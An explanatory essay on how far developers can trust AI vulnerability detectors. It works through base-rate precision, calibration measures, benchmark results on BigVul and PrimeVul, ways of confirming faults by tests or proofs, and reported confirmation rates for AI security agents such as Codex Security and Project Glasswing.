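People are unlikely to notice on their own that an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which users who saw explanations one at a time rated unfaithful ones as just as trustworthy as genuine ones. They also cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which showing confidence scores made people's trust better calibrated but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell right predictions from wrong ones with similar scores.

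### Faults outside the highlight

Over-reliance can also affect how developers review code that a tool doesn't flag. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, in 12 small Java and Python programs and had 29 developers review the programs. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by ChatGPT, and some from a review that listed every planted problem and that participants believed was automatic.

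The developers kept 89% of the issues in ChatGPT's review. They also concentrated on the places it flagged, whereas people who started without a review commented on many different parts of the code. With ChatGPT's review, developers reported more minor problems but not a larger number of serious ones.

A highlight could narrow a developer's attention in the same way. Someone who rightly dismisses the `memcpy` in `save_name` might never read the `strcpy` above it. An accurate list of faults would prevent this, but it might not save time. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, even the complete review saved none, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

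## What could justify acting on a prediction besides an explanation?

A developer who doesn't know why a detector raised an alert may still have good grounds for acting on it. The detector's track record on similar code gives the odds that an alert is real before anyone reads the code. Evidence can also come from the code itself. A test that makes `save_name` write past the end of its array would show that this particular fault exists, but someone has to build and run such a test for each alert.

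### How often is an alert right?

The share of alerts that are right depends on how rare faults are, as well as on the detector. Suppose a project has 1,000 functions and 10 of them are faulty. The detector finds 80% of the faulty functions and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It raises 8 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so only about 14% of its alerts are right. In general,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)q)

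where π is the share of functions that are faulty, r is the recall and q is the false positive rate. On a test set with 500 faulty and 500 sound functions, the same detector would raise 400 true alerts and 25 false ones, for a precision of 94%. For half of its alerts to be right in the realistic case, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%.

Accuracy hides this problem. The detector classifies about 95% of the 1,000 functions correctly, but a detector that never raised an alert would score 99%. Ding and colleagues reject accuracy for this reason, and they object to the F-measure because it combines missed faults and false alarms into one number, which doesn't show whether developers could tolerate the false alarms. They propose setting the alert threshold so that the detector flags at most 0.5% of sound functions, then measuring the share of vulnerable functions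 it misses.

### Detector scores on cleaner data

Ding and colleagues used both measures to compare BigVul with PrimeVul, their dataset with better labels, no exact duplicates and a split by date. The results for two of their models, from 2024, were:

| Model and measure | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, F-measure | 63% | 4% | 21% |
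| StarCoder2, F-measure | 68% | 3% | 18% |
| CodeBERT, vulnerable functions missed | 82% | 96% | 89% |
| StarCoder2, vulnerable functions missed | 69% | 97% | 90% |

At the miss rate in the last column, CodeBERT would find about one of the ten faults in the 1,000-function project and raise about five false alerts.

The drop is too large for exact duplicates to explain. In BigVul's test set, 12.7% of the vulnerable functions also appear in the training data. Judging by its scores, StarCoder2 found roughly 70% of the vulnerable functions, and removing the copies would lower that to about 66% at worst. Vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul's test set (2.7%, compared with about 6% in BigVul). That difference alone would lower StarCoder2's F-measure from 68% to about 56%, even if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

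Most of the drop must therefore come from the new labels, the split by date, and the removal of near copies that a random split leaves in both the training and test sets. Ding and colleagues changed all of these together, so their results can't separate the effects. Most of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul also aren't vulnerable, and training on those wrong labels may be why the middle column is the worst.

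PrimeVul also pairs vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 labelled both versions correctly in only 2.3% of pairs and labelled both safe in 88%. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, did no better than random guessing.

Later work still treats these pairs as hard. *VulInstruct* (2025) tests on 838 functions from them and calls the benchmark challenging even for state-of-the-art language models. In the use-after-free test by Hu and colleagues, models from 2026 still flagged both versions in a third or more of pairs. Ristea and colleagues found no significant upward trend in reported F-measures on the three most popular datasets. However, their survey mostly covers work available by September 2024, and the papers prepare the data differently.

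These results don't show the limit of what current systems can do, because a benchmark that gives a model only one function leaves out the function's callers and doesn't let the model run code. The strongest systems of 2026 use the callers and run code.

### Does a score of 0.9 mean 90%?

Precision is an average over all alerts, but a detector also gives each prediction a score. If the scores are calibrated, predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and computes

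ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where acc is the share of predictions in bin Bₘ that are right and conf is their average confidence. Suppose 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 70 are right, while another 100 have a confidence of 0.6 and 50 are right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.15.

A low ECE doesn't make the scores useful. If the detector gave all 200 predictions a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be 0, because 60% of them are right, but a developer could no longer use the scores to tell the better group from the worse one. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), partly reflects this difference, though here the constant score still does slightly better, at 0.240 against 0.255 for the detector's actual scores.

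In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) measured the calibration of seven code models, including CodeBERT and four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On vulnerability detection, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 1.8% to 48.7%. The highest values come from treating uncertainty measures such as mutual information as probabilities, which they were not designed to be. CodeBERT's ordinary confidence had an ECE of 14.6%. Its Brier score was 0.244, worse than the 0.232 that a constant confidence equal to its 63% accuracy would have scored.

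The confidence scores were still useful for ranking predictions. Rathnasuriya and Yang removed the least confident predictions step by step, measured the accuracy of the rest at each step, and averaged the results. For CodeBERT this average was about 75%, well above the model's overall accuracy, which is roughly the average a random ordering would give.

Recalibration can bring a model's confidence scores closer to its actual accuracy, but it hardly changes how those scores rank predictions. The researchers fitted a correction on held-out predictions, using either an S-shaped curve (Platt scaling) or a rising step function (isotonic regression). Platt scaling often brought ECE below 9%, and isotonic regression often brought it below 5%. A simpler method, temperature scaling, raised CodeBERT's ECE from 14.6% to 20.3%. The ranking score stayed near 75% throughout, since a correction that maps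 higher scores to higher scores doesn't change their order. Isotonic regression can even lose information because it gives many different scores the same corrected value.

A weakness of the study is that its vulnerability data come from Devign, where Ding and colleagues judged only 24% of the "vulnerable" labels in a sample of 50 to be correct. Scores calibrated on Devign therefore estimate how likely code is to be labeled vulnerable, and those labels are often wrong.

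Calibration also depends on how common faults are. About 46% of Devign's functions are labelled vulnerable. If a score of 0.80 meant an 80% chance of vulnerability there, the same score would mean only about a 5% chance in a project where 1% of functions are vulnerable, even if vulnerable and safe functions looked just as they do in Devign. A team therefore has to calibrate on its own code and recalibrate as the code changes. With a threshold chosen on earlier code, X-LocVul missed every vulnerable function in later code.

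Language models can give their confidence in words or numbers, but this isn't a track record either. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write code for 100 security-sensitive Python tasks and estimate the probability that it was secure, then ran ordinary tests and exploit tests on the code. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, produced secure code in 12% to 15% of cases. In about a third of all cases, its code was insecure but it had estimated at least a 0.8 probability that the code was secure.

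Some of this overconfidence comes from the scoring. The prompt told the model to assume the code worked, but the scoring counted code that failed its ordinary tests as insecure. The error was larger on a second set of tasks, which asked for patches to real multi-file projects, and GPT-4o-mini's average ECE rose from 0.411 to 0.697. One other method had an ECE near zero, but only because it computed confidence from the test results.

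### Checking the fault itself

Evidence about the code doesn't depend on the detector's record. A 30-character name that makes `save_name` overwrite memory is just as convincing if the alert came from a model that is wrong 86% of the time. The main kinds of check establish different things:

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Failing test | The code breaks a stated expectation for one input | Whether the expectation is right |
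| Reproduced crash | The program really fails when it runs on that input | Whether real users can supply the input, and how much harm it does |
| Data-flow trace | An analyser found a route from outside input to the dangerous operation | Whether the program can ever follow that route |
| Proof | A stated property holds for every input, under stated assumptions | Anything outside the property or the assumptions |

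A test that calls `save_name` directly with a long name will always cause the overflow, even if every caller limits names to 15 characters and the program therefore has no vulnerability. A more convincing test sends the long name through the program's normal interface, so that it has to pass every check before it reaches `save_name`.

A trace covers that route without running the program, which helps when the program is hard to run. But no analyser can decide for every program whether it is free of vulnerabilities, so practical tools approximate, as Ristea and colleagues explain. For example, an analyser might miss a length check written in an unusual way and then report a route that no long name can take.

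A proof can also justify dismissing an alert. If a tool proves that no caller passes more than 15 characters to `save_name`, the developer can dismiss the alert on that function, at least until someone adds another caller. But the proof would not show whether shortening names could give two users the same name. The proof also holds only if the tool's model of C matches what the compiler does.

A check that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose a team tries to reproduce all 58 or so alerts from the project with 1,000 functions. It confirms six of the eight real faults and no false alerts. The six confirmed alerts are certain to be real, but two of the other 52 or so are real too. An unconfirmed alert now has about a 4% chance of being real, down from 14% but still four times the chance of a fault in a function picked at random.

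Ristea and colleagues say that building a working exploit takes many more resources than detecting a vulnerability. But building one removes false positives and leaves a test that can later confirm the repair.

### Systems that test their findings first

The leading systems now include such checks. Those in the AI Cyber Challenge had to exploit the vulnerabilities they found as well as patch them. OpenAI's *Codex Security*, the March 2026 announcement of a security agent, describes a similar process. The agent studies a repository, describes what an attacker might target, and uses that description to search for faults that matter. It then tests its findings in an isolated environment "where possible" and proposes a patch. On its help page, OpenAI defines this validation as trying to reproduce the fault before showing it to the user.

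Techzine's *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to detect vulnerabilities in AI code* adds that the system logs findings that fail its reproduction test, so that developers can check them for real faults. This is a sensible precaution, because failing to reproduce a fault is weak evidence that it isn't real.

OpenAI reports that the false positive rate fell by more than half during the trial period, but doesn't give the rate before or after. It might have fallen from 80% to 35% or from 10% to 4%, and a developer would treat alerts differently in each case. OpenAI also reports critical findings in under 0.1% of 1.2 million scanned commits. This shows that the system raises few critical alerts, but it doesn't show how many of them are right.

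Anthropic publishes how often reviewers confirm its model's findings. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, it gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to find vulnerabilities in their own software, and it scanned open-source projects itself. Outside security firms reproduce each finding they review, reassess its severity and write a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave results in May for 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from these firms, confirmed that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical.

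By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 candidate findings from its Claude models on a public dashboard. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Even allowing for reviewer error, that rate is far above the 14% in the worked example.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as a true positive in its 94.2% rate if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. The rate therefore doesn't measure how many of the bugs matter. It also covers only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritises the more serious ones for review, so the rate for the rest could be different.

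A further 3,225 findings went to maintainers without an outside review, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the maintainers of curl, a download tool, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service were not vulnerabilities. They had confirmed six as low severity and had nine still to assess. This is a small sample from one project, but it is a reason not to apply the 94.2% figure to unreviewed reports.

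VulnCheck also questions how the rate could rise while Anthropic was marking more findings as duplicates or withdrawing them. The definition partly explains this, because a duplicate of a real bug still counts as real. *Glasswing* (2026), by the German news site KIberblick, compares the criticism with Anthropic's figures and likewise concludes that some of it holds and some rests on a misreading. For example, VulnCheck counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard reports 629 patched vulnerabilities.

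The outside firms work with Anthropic, and most of the details are still confidential. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected in June that the company was asking for trust without releasing details. The ledger now contains a digital fingerprint of each listed finding, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed what it first recorded, but they can't check whether the finding is right until the details are public.

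Patches are better evidence, because they come from people who know the code and have no stake in the model's reputation. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that it found while testing Mythos Preview. But a missing patch proves little, since volunteer maintainers are overloaded and some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

### Does a confirmed fault still need a faithful explanation?

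Developers mostly don't need an explanation of a model's prediction to decide whether to repair a confirmed fault. Suppose a long name sent through the normal interface makes `save_name` crash. The overflow is there whether the detector reacted to the `strcpy`, the `memcpy` or the name of the function. The developer still needs to understand the code to choose a good repair, but an explanation of the model's computation wouldn't help with that. The developer can also use the crash to test the repair, which isn't possible with highlighted lines alone.

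The argument for a faithful explanation is that a check covers only one fault, while a detector examines thousands of functions. If the detector flagged `save_name` because of its harmless `memcpy`, the confirmed crash would strengthen the false impression that the detector recognises unsafe copies, whereas a faithful explanation would correct that impression.

A team could also discover this weakness without an explainer, by measuring how many known unsafe copies the detector misses. They would then know how often it fails, but perhaps not why, which an engineer needs to know to fix it. So explanations are most useful for maintaining the detector, while someone handling a single alert gains more from a test.

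This argument is weaker when predictions are hard to test. Some faults occur only when two threads run in a particular order, or only on hardware that the tester doesn't have. Others don't cause a crash. If a program lets an employee open a colleague's file, only someone who knows the company's rules can tell whether that is a fault. Even for ordinary bugs, Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report them. When a team can check only some alerts, a calibrated score can help it choose which ones. A good explanation might also help, if the team has measured that its explanations separate true alerts from false ones.

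### Slow code, awkward code and code with no alert

A developer can check a prediction that a change will slow a program down by timing the program before and after the change, but a benchmark that shows no difference doesn't rule out a slowdown. Timings vary from run to run, and a slowdown may appear only with the amount of data or number of users that the real service has. A profiler, which records where a program spends its time, can at least show whether the suspicious line runs often enough to matter.

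Maintainability has no comparable test. If a model predicts that a file will be hard to change, the outcome may take months to appear, and it depends partly on who makes the changes. Developers can still check how often the model's past predictions were right. For a single file, though, they mostly have to judge the stated reasons, so it matters more that the prediction depended on those reasons. A developer who learns that the prediction depended only on the file's length can decide whether length is a problem in this case.

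A verdict of "safe" is the hardest to check, because there is no suspected fault to reproduce. In the project with 1,000 functions, the detector leaves about 942 unflagged, and two of them are faulty, so the chance of a fault falls from 1% to about 0.2% when a function is unflagged. With CodeBERT's miss rate on PrimeVul, the chance would fall only to about 0.9%, which is too small a drop to justify skipping a review.

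Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend measuring this kind of error directly, as the share of vulnerable functions among those a team would accept as safe. Average calibration error can't replace that measurement. If 1% of functions are vulnerable, a model that calls every function safe with a confidence of 0.99 is perfectly calibrated but finds none of the vulnerable ones.

More testing can lower the remaining risk, but tests cover only the inputs someone tried. A proof can cover every possible input, for one property at a time. For most unflagged code, a team has neither a proof nor a test aimed at the fault the detector may have missed, so the team has to rely on its own review and the detector's measured miss rate.
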